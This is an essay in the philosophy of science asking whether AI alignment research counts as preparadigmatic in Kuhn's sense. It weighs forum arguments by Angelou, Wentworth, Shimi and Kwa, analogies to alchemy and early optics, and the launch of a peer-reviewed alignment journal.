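The APA's definition combines youth with disagreement, and many people probably had several of these conditions in mind at once. The conditions often occur together, but a young field can have a paradigm from the start if its founders bring one from an older science, and optics lacked one for two thousand years. A field whose members all shared badly chosen questions would still be preparadigmatic by Berg's definition, but not by one based on disagreement.

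The EA Forum post of August 2022 is the clearest example of someone using the word to describe disagreement. Its writer took "pre-paradigmatic" to suggest that disputes about the field's foundations would eventually clear up, and questioned whether this would happen by itself. Physicists gave up classical mechanics for very small objects because it made wrong predictions about the light from hot bodies and about how light knocks electrons out of metal. Alignment researchers could not test their theories on AGI in this way, and they disagreed about how much they could learn from weaker systems. One extreme view was that methods that worked on weaker systems would also work on AGI, so ordinary experiments would settle most disputes, while the opposite view was that success with weaker systems would be no evidence of success with AGI. The writer thought this dispute was perhaps the biggest obstacle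 to agreement.

In earlier drafts the writer had called the goal a "paradigmatic" field, but dropped the word because it suggested that everyone should do similar research. The writer asked researchers to agree only on conditional statements, such as that a particular agenda would contribute meaningfully to aligning AGI if it succeeded. They could accept many such statements and still disagree about which agenda was most likely to succeed. To reach this agreement, the writer wanted them to state their assumptions more clearly, invite others to attack those assumptions, and perhaps hold conferences on the foundations of their work.

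A LessWrong commenter who took "preparadigmatic" to mean lacking standards drew a much harsher conclusion. The commenter imagined a line from mathematics to chemistry before atomic theory, and placed alignment near the chemistry end and research on language models and similar systems much closer to mathematics. The commenter doubted that anyone would dispute where alignment belonged, and the person who replied did not. Since researchers in a preparadigmatic field do not yet know what good work is, the commenter expected them to discard more than 80% of their output eventually, and thought outsiders had little reason to engage with it. The 80% figure was a guess, though. According to Kuhn, Newton drew on all the earlier schools of optics, so an outsider who ignored them would have missed material that later proved useful.

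For shminux, the main consequence was uncertainty. In the post, shminux asked how anyone could be very confident that AI would or would not cause human extinction when the subject had neither "empirical confirmation, nor sound science behind it". Confident pessimists argued that there were many ways to die, only one chance to get things right, and no step-by-step instructions. Confident optimists expected AI to resemble earlier inventions, which had disrupted society but done more good than harm. shminux could follow both arguments but thought people reasoning without hard data should allow for errors they could not identify.

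The absence of a paradigm is not enough to support this conclusion. A lack of agreement among alignment researchers can itself be a reason for pessimism if people are about to build a system that is dangerous unless those researchers succeed. An optimist might be confident for reasons unrelated to alignment research, such as believing that nobody will build such a system soon. The commenter who expected most alignment research to be discarded made a similar distinction. If the arguments for a high risk of extinction do not depend on that research, its immaturity gives machine-learning engineers no reason to ignore them.

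The choice of meaning also affects what researchers should do next. Wentworth advised them to explain their frames at length, so that shared ones could develop. A later LessWrong commenter, who had read Kuhn, thought this was a mistake and that people had misunderstood the word "paradigm". The commenter took it to mean an approach that has proved itself by solving problems that rival schools also consider important. The commenter argued that researchers should therefore ask people with other views which problems matter to them, and then solve some of them with their own methods. The results would have to impress people as different as Soares, Christiano and Jan Leike, but those people would not have to adopt the researchers' frame first.

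## Did the evidence show that alignment was preparadigmatic in Kuhn's sense?

In 2023 shminux wrote that people accepted that alignment was preparadigmatic "in the Kuhnian sense", but few forum writers had compared the field with Kuhn's account point by point. Eleni Angelou, who had worked in the philosophy of science for years, came closest, in several essays written around 2022. She and others gave fairly good evidence that the field had not settled on a single approach. Their evidence that alignment was an immature science, rather than a divided field or a branch of engineering, is much weaker.

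### Angelou's case

Angelou made her fullest case in a paper for a graduate seminar, which she posted on the EA Forum as a work in progress in late 2022 or soon after. She described AI safety as a young subfield of AI that was becoming its own paradigm. She argued that researchers would have to reach Kuhn's stage of normal science before they could solve the alignment problem, and she listed three difficulties they faced in the meantime.

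Angelou wrote that without a paradigm, all hypotheses, proposals and agendas seem equally promising, so alignment researchers had no way to narrow down what to work on. In 2022 she counted three main research directions. The first was assistance games, an approach associated with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI system has to learn what the person it is helping wants. The second was agent foundations. The third was "prosaic alignment", which aims to align systems built with roughly today's methods. For this direction she cited three proposals by Paul Christiano and his colleagues. She thought it highly controversial whether any of the three directions would qualify as a paradigm by itself.

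This is her best evidence, because anyone can look up the three directions and see that they start from different assumptions. But she altered Kuhn's point. Kuhn wrote that without a paradigm, all the *facts* are likely to seem equally relevant. Early natural histories of heat, for example, listed the warmth of dung heaps alongside results that later proved revealing. Alignment researchers did not find all agendas equally promising. Wentworth, for one, thought that some well-funded organizations were not trying to solve the core problems. Such researchers resembled the members of Kuhn's early schools, who were sure which phenomena mattered.

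Angelou's second difficulty was that most researchers were fundamentally confused about their field. She inferred this from a line in Wentworth's *The Plan* about sorting out "our fundamental confusions about agency", but one researcher's plan is weak evidence about experts in general. Kuhn does associate the early stage with confusion. To explain why electricians progressed faster once they shared Franklin's theory, he quotes Francis Bacon's maxim that "Truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion." But a field's literature can be confused even when each school is sure of its own view, so asking researchers whether they feel confused is a poor way to tell whether their field is at that stage.

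The third difficulty was a lack of institutions. According to Angelou, the field had no firm definition of who counted as an AI safety scientist, and it did not yet have peer-reviewed journals, regular conferences, university courses or professorships. This was already changing, since she mentioned in a footnote an introductory alignment course at Stanford and an advanced one planned for spring 2023. She also cited an estimate that about 400 people worldwide worked directly on AI safety, some of them not scientists. A field that small might have no professorships whether or not it had a paradigm.

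The missing definition is stronger evidence, because Kuhn wrote that a new paradigm brings "a new and more rigid definition of the field". He added that people who cannot fit their work to it have to carry on in isolation or join another group. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) reports that researchers still have no consensus in practice on what makes a research topic part of AI safety. However, "AI safety" is a broader label than "alignment" and increasingly includes proposals for governing AI, so the lack of consensus may have nothing to do with alignment research.

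Angelou then listed what a paradigm would have to do for AI safety. Among other things, it would prepare students, select the facts worth measuring, define the problems, supply standards for solutions, and guarantee that stable solutions exist. She could have said more about the guarantee, because scientists doing normal science expect their puzzles to have solutions, but alignment researchers had no such assurance about their main problem.

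### Alchemy or archaeology?

In *Alignment's phlogiston*, which she called a quick reaction, Angelou had already responded to Shimi's comparison of alignment with archaeology. She argued that if the comparison held, either alignment was not pre-paradigmatic or archaeology was not a mature science. Archaeologists cannot observe their subject as physicists can, but they share a view of how to study it. She doubted that the average archaeologist would admit to being fundamentally confused.

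The dilemma is too strict. Shimi had compared the two fields only in that researchers in both cannot experiment directly on what they want to understand, and a mature science can share that difficulty with an immature one. Still, her example shows why the difficulty is not evidence of a missing paradigm.

Angelou thought alchemy was a closer match for alignment. The alchemists were deeply confused about their methods and their chances of success, but they agreed on what they wanted: the philosophers' stone, eternal youth and health, and a way to turn one metal into another. Like alignment researchers, they were looking for something that did not yet exist and would change human life. Angelou wanted to know exactly how alchemy became chemistry, so that alignment researchers could look for their own phlogiston and eventually oxygen.

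A reader answered that the chemical revolution had made chemistry a science through discoveries about the composition of air, oxidation and the conservation of mass. The reader thought alignment, by comparison, had several vague concepts with no firm grounding in theory or experiment, and probably lacked some essential ones. The reader speculated that there might be something like a "conservation of interpretability".

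By Kuhn's chronology, the reader chose the wrong event. Kuhn placed chemistry's pre-paradigm period before Robert Boyle and Herman Boerhaave, and treated Lavoisier's oxygen theory as a revolution against an existing paradigm. Angelou's metaphor fits Kuhn's account better, because a first paradigm can be as wrong as phlogiston and still give researchers a common basis for their work.

The comparison is weak evidence, though, because Angelou chose a field that everyone knows became a science. Kuhn also mentions astrology, which was once an integral part of astronomy and then carried on for centuries in isolation from professional science. No one can tell from the confusion and high hopes in alignment which of the two fields it resembles. Angelou also weakens her case in a footnote by citing a paper that argues a science can be mature without being unified, since disunity was one of her main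 reasons for calling alignment immature.

In *There is no royal road to alignment*, she expressed more doubt. She still defended the claim that AI safety was pre-paradigmatic, but "with the poor epistemological tools" available to her. She suspected that alignment looked unusual mainly to the people working in it, much as people feel unique until they hear about others' experiences.

In the same essay, Angelou wrote that work is engineering if theory does not come first. She concluded that building AGI as fast as possible is engineering and making it safe is science. If she was right, alignment falls within the scope of Kuhn's theory. But Kuhn did not think theory always came first in the sciences. He wrote that crafts such as medicine, calendar making and metallurgy gave early scientists facts they could not have found by casual observation, and that technology had often been vital to the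 emergence of a new science. Angelou's rule would exclude from science some of the practical work that sciences grew out of.

### The forum authors' evidence against Kuhn's signs

A field can be divided into schools and still have a paradigm. Kuhn gives an example in a footnote on electricity. In 1759, after electricians had begun to accept Franklin's theory, Robert Symmer proposed that there were two electrical fluids rather than one. Electricians disagreed about this for many years, but they soon concluded that no experiment could distinguish the two versions, and both sides went on using everything that Franklin's theory provided. Whether alignment was preparadigmatic or merely divided therefore depends partly on whether its schools could use each other's results.

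Shared beliefs do not prove that a field has a paradigm either. Before Franklin, most electrical experimenters read each other's works and drew on the same mechanical philosophy of matter, yet Kuhn found only a "family resemblance" between their theories. LessWrong users could have read the same essays about AI risk and still lacked a common basis for research.

The table sets the main kinds of evidence from the forums against Kuhn's signs.

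| Evidence | Corresponding sign in Kuhn | How well supported | Could a divided field or engineering produce it too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agendas that assume different kinds of AI system and have different aims | Competing schools | Documented in published research | Yes, unless the schools cannot use each other's results |
| Researchers who reject each other's methods and standards | Deep, frequent debate over methods | Documented in a few exchanges; otherwise testimony | Less easily, if the disputes run through the whole field |
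| Writers who explain their approach from the beginning | Each writer starts from first principles | Documented, but guides and funders encouraged it | Yes, since forum posts have mixed audiences |
| Readers who need an author's name to place a post | No shared training | Testimony from Shimi and Arnold | Yes, if authors leave out context |
| Researchers who say they are confused | None directly | Testimony, mostly from MIRI and Wentworth | Yes; mathematicians were confused about infinity |
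| A subject that does not exist yet | None | Argument and analogy | Yes; it may explain disagreement but does not show any |
| Few journals, courses or professorships | Institutions of a specialty | Documented | Yes, in a small or new field |
| Resemblance to early optics or to alchemy | The pattern as a whole | Analogy | Yes; Kuhn found the pattern in some creative fields too |

The top two rows contain the best evidence. Shimi's three examples of alignment research differ from the dispute between one-fluid and two-fluid theories because progress on one might not help with the others. His exchange about formal methods is also relevant because it concerned whether a whole set of techniques had any bearing on alignment.

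Shimi, Wentworth and Angelou did not check how far researchers used results from other schools. Someone could check this with citations, which Kuhn recommended for identifying scientific communities. Kirchner and colleagues came closest by identifying subfields in the literature, but subfields also emerge in mature sciences. In later work, Kuhn described how new specialties split off from an older field, or form where two fields overlap, as molecular biology did, and then gradually acquire their own journals, societies and often university chairs.

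Kuhn thought new fields usually pass through a stage of rival schools starting from nothing, but he made an exception for those, like biochemistry, that form by dividing and recombining mature specialties. If alignment is a subfield of AI, as Angelou called it, some of its researchers may have inherited a paradigm from machine learning, including ways of training models, running experiments and judging results. In a later book chapter, Angelou argued that alignment needs its own paradigm because the necessary research goes beyond what people usually ask of work in machine learning. Even if that is true of the whole problem, part of the field may have a working paradigm.

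### Did people misread Kuhn?

In a comment, Thomas Kwa objected to Wentworth's advice that researchers should explain their frames at length. He based his objection on Kuhn's statement that paradigms gain their status by solving a few problems that practitioners recognize as acute, and solving them better than their competitors do. Kwa thought a field arrives at a paradigm when one researcher does work so impressive that it proves part of a frame correct, not when researchers talk until they all accept some weighted average of their frames. He later added that a researcher has to develop a frame far enough to solve something with it before attempting problems that rival schools consider important.

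Kwa's reading matches the history of electricity, where Franklin won people over largely by explaining the Leyden jar. But it leaves out half of Kuhn's definition, which is that a paradigm must also leave its followers plenty of problems to solve. An impressive result that only settled a question would therefore not start a paradigm.

Kwa criticised what people did with the label but left open whether it was accurate, writing of what to do "to the extent alignment is still preparadigmatic". His reading does suggest a test of its accuracy: whether any result had won over researchers from rival schools.

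A possible case comes from outside the field. In *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry*, Guzey wrote that alignment had long seemed to him stuck and without clear ideas or problems. He thought machine-learning researchers avoided it because they could not demonstrate progress without practical problems and solid benchmarks. He changed his mind after reading a paper in which Collin Burns and colleagues showed how to learn something about what a large language model "believes" without people labelling any data. Guzey saw this as a first step towards evaluating AI systems that nobody understands.

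Guzey's conversion does not meet the test, because he was one reader and did not belong to a rival school. He also said he did not know whether alignment was really turning into chemistry, and he advised newcomers to stop reading the literature and think for themselves. People who share a paradigm have reason to learn the literature, because it contains the results they build on. Guzey also used the word differently from Kwa and Wentworth. For him a field begins as speculation, becomes "semi-real" and pre-paradigmatic, and then becomes established, so reaching the pre-paradigmatic stage would be progress.

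### Does Kuhn's account apply to alignment?

In another LessWrong thread, someone called the idea of preparadigmatic science overrated and gave five reasons. One was that the word causes misunderstandings, and the other four were about whether Kuhn's account suits the field.

The critic pointed out that Kuhn's ideas are not universally accepted and have no clear empirical support apart from the case studies in his book. The critic would reconsider if somebody defined terms such as "paradigm" and "normal science" measurably and tested the theory on data since the 1960s. This is a strong objection to treating Kuhn's stages as a forecast. Angelou expected the field to enter its paradigmatic phase in the near future, and Wentworth gave it about five years. If Kuhn's sequence is unreliable, it gives no reason to expect that a field with rival schools will ever unite. The objection is weaker when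 "preparadigmatic" only describes the field's current state, because people can observe that researchers share no methods or standards without believing anything about stages.

Dallas Baptist University's *Overview & Questions on Thomas Kuhn's 1969 Postscript* lists a related charge that Kuhn had to answer, which was that he confused describing science with prescribing how to do it. Forum writers often moved just as quickly from describing alignment to prescribing how to work on it. A reader can accept their description and reject their advice, or the reverse.

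The critic's next reason was that AI safety researchers want to produce a particular artifact, a superintelligence that is good for humanity. Kuhn wrote largely about sciences whose members want to discover something and can disagree completely about what counts as progress or as an explanation. According to the critic, AI safety researchers agree much more about their goal but are confused about how to reach it. The critic thought the community had paid too much attention to Kuhn and too little to complex engineering projects such as the Apollo programme.

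Kuhn did separate fields such as medicine and technology from the sciences, and he exempted them from his institutional signs. He also wrote that engineers and many doctors must work on urgent problems whether or not they have the tools, while scientists need not. Alignment researchers are closer to the engineers in this way, which supports the critic. But Kuhn did not say that such fields cannot have rival schools. Angelou's example of the alchemists is also a partial reply to the critic, because they agreed on their goals for centuries and this did not give them a common method.

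It is also unclear how far alignment researchers agreed about their goals. Most wanted AI systems to behave well, but Shimi used "well-behaved" as a placeholder because researchers had no settled definition of it, and Wentworth did not know what kind of thing human values are. Dovetail reports a generally agreed cluster of problems, yet describes many of its own research problems as deconfusion or the search for definitions. The Apollo engineers could rely on Newtonian mechanics and knew what a successful landing would be. The comparison with Apollo suits alignment only if researchers already have something equivalent, and Wentworth denied that they do, using rockets and satellites as his examples.

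The critic wrote that physicists can often discover a concept, such as temperature, that lets them describe the world with simple laws. The critic thought agents were likely to be complex and hard to predict, so theories about them would probably look more like biology. Researchers might then understand the subject well enough to communicate about it long before they knew the exact mechanisms, and they would do much of their work after reaching that first understanding.

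This undermines Angelou's expectation that AI safety would find quantitative laws once its researchers had committed to a theory. She had in mind Boyle's law, Coulomb's law and Joule's formula, which Kuhn used to argue that scientists need a paradigm to discover such laws. But Kuhn's terms can still be used despite the objection, because he thought parts of biology had paradigms too, and gave the study of heredity as an example of a field that had acquired its first fairly recently. A paradigm for alignment could consist of shared examples and methods without elegant equations.

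Alex and Elizabeth, in *Empirical vs. mathematical joints of nature*, raise a similar question about agent foundations, which they think is more like mathematics than science. They were planning to study how a paradigm formed in chaos theory, and were unsure what having one would mean in either subject. They consider defining a paradigm as a set of methods that people generally agree are successful at solving problems. A branch of mathematics can have a paradigm in that sense, so agent foundations could meaningfully be said to lack one.

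The critic's last reason was that until recently researchers had no artificial agents to study, and so no tools for developing testable theories of agency or alignment. By the time of the comment, somewhat capable AI systems existed, which had allowed interpretability research to start. The critic therefore thought Kuhn's account applied better to interpretability than to alignment as a whole, and expected the account to become more useful as researchers learned to measure agency, misalignment and control.

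Olah and colleagues had applied the term to interpretability in 2020, before it was common in writing about alignment. Interpretability also has something like a Leyden jar, since people from different schools can examine the same network. A reader of Ruby's dialogue *Conversation about paradigms* imagined what an interpretability paradigm might assume, for example that the operations inside a network are mostly linear and that the system mostly keeps no memory of earlier states. If researchers kept finding results that these assumptions could not explain, they would need a new paradigm. Nobody could describe the failure of an alignment paradigm so concretely, because researchers did not agree on what it would assume.

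But the critic's reasoning can also support calling the rest of the field preparadigmatic. If researchers lacked the tools to make testable predictions about alignment, they lacked something normal science requires. The critic and Wentworth largely agreed that these tools were missing, but disagreed about whether Kuhn's word was a helpful way to describe this.

### What the label still asserts under the Postscript

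A reader who defended Kuhn against Shimi's *No one-size-fit-all epistemic strategy* cited Kuhn's Postscript, by way of the chatbot Gemini, for the idea that smaller paradigms can coexist within a dominant one. The same reader described alignment as a pre-paradigmatic field in which "multiple paradigms compete". That description contradicts itself in the terms of Kuhn's 1962 book but not in those of the Postscript, where every school has shared beliefs and examples of some kind.

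If the schools of alignment already had paradigms in that weak sense, someone who calls the field preparadigmatic can still mean either of two things:

- No school's approach guides the field as a whole.
- No school has shared examples good enough to give its members soluble puzzles and clues to solving them.

The evidence supports the first claim well for the years up to 2023. Researchers with different agendas made different assumptions in print, and no one pointed to a result that had drawn most of them to a single approach. Critics of the label did not dispute this. The claim is fairly modest, though, because it could also be true of a field with several productive specialties.

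The second claim is closer to what Kuhn meant in the Postscript, and its accuracy depends on the group of researchers. It describes agent foundations well, since researchers there were still looking for definitions and Wentworth called the next step "wide open". It is more doubtful for the study of circuits in neural networks. Researchers there had puzzles with a recognised kind of solution, such as explaining why a curve detector responds and testing the explanation by editing the network's weights, even if Olah and colleagues thought interpretability as a whole had no agreed standards.

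So shminux's statement that "the whole field" was pre-paradigmatic holds only in the modest sense. Other writers did not choose between the two claims. *Who ordered alignment's apple?*, for example, compares scientific intuition with the unconscious calculations of someone catching a ball. It accepts without argument that alignment is at a pre-paradigmatic stage, then applies the comparison to it.

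### A journal for alignment

One of the signs that Angelou relied on has since changed. In the 2026 post *An Alignment Journal*, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay announced a peer-reviewed journal for the field, with themselves as managing editors. Its first advisers were Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, Marcus Hutter and Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. A later post, *The Alignment Journal*, introduced a senior editorial board. By then the editors had begun inviting authors to submit selected papers, and they planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026.

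The absence of such a journal was never strong evidence that alignment lacked a paradigm. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, even established machine-learning researchers had largely abandoned journals for preprint servers, to avoid slow publishers and reduce the risk of someone else publishing first. Safety researchers who expected human-level AI within a few years had even less patience for formal publication.

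The new journal is not good evidence of a paradigm either. Kuhn associated specialist journals with a group's acceptance of a single paradigm, but Riedel and MacKinlay gave other reasons for starting theirs. They said that peer review in alignment was fragmented and that some kinds of work had no suitable pool of reviewers. They wanted to publish research that needs more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but is unlikely to get into a machine-learning conference, for example because it does not improve the score on a widely accepted benchmark. They also wanted to offer "institutional legitimacy" and improve the standing of researchers who took part. Kuhn had warned that journals stop being a reliable sign of a paradigm once they have prestige of their own.

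The journal's scope is not tied to a single approach. The journal will begin with foundational research, including agent theory, formal safety proofs, supervision of very capable systems and the theory behind interpretability, along with experiments that inform any of these. The editors called "AI Alignment" a "broad and often contested label" and left it to the editorial board to widen, narrow or shift the scope later.

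Some of the journal's plans resemble publishing practices in a mature science. When a reader of *An Alignment Journal* on LessWrong suggested summaries for journalists, an editor replied that the primary audience was other researchers. In Kuhn's account, researchers with a paradigm write brief articles for colleagues, whereas Franklin wrote his book on electricity for anyone interested in the subject. The follow-up post on features and policies, also called *An Alignment Journal*, says authors may post preprints but may not publish the same work in another journal or conference.

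Each accepted paper will also carry a short guide by its reviewers on its audience, contribution and caveats. Shimi had complained in 2021 that he needed an author's name to work out where new research belonged. The guides could give readers that context without the name. Whether readers can place a paper without either the name or the guide would be better evidence about the state of the field than the journal's existence.
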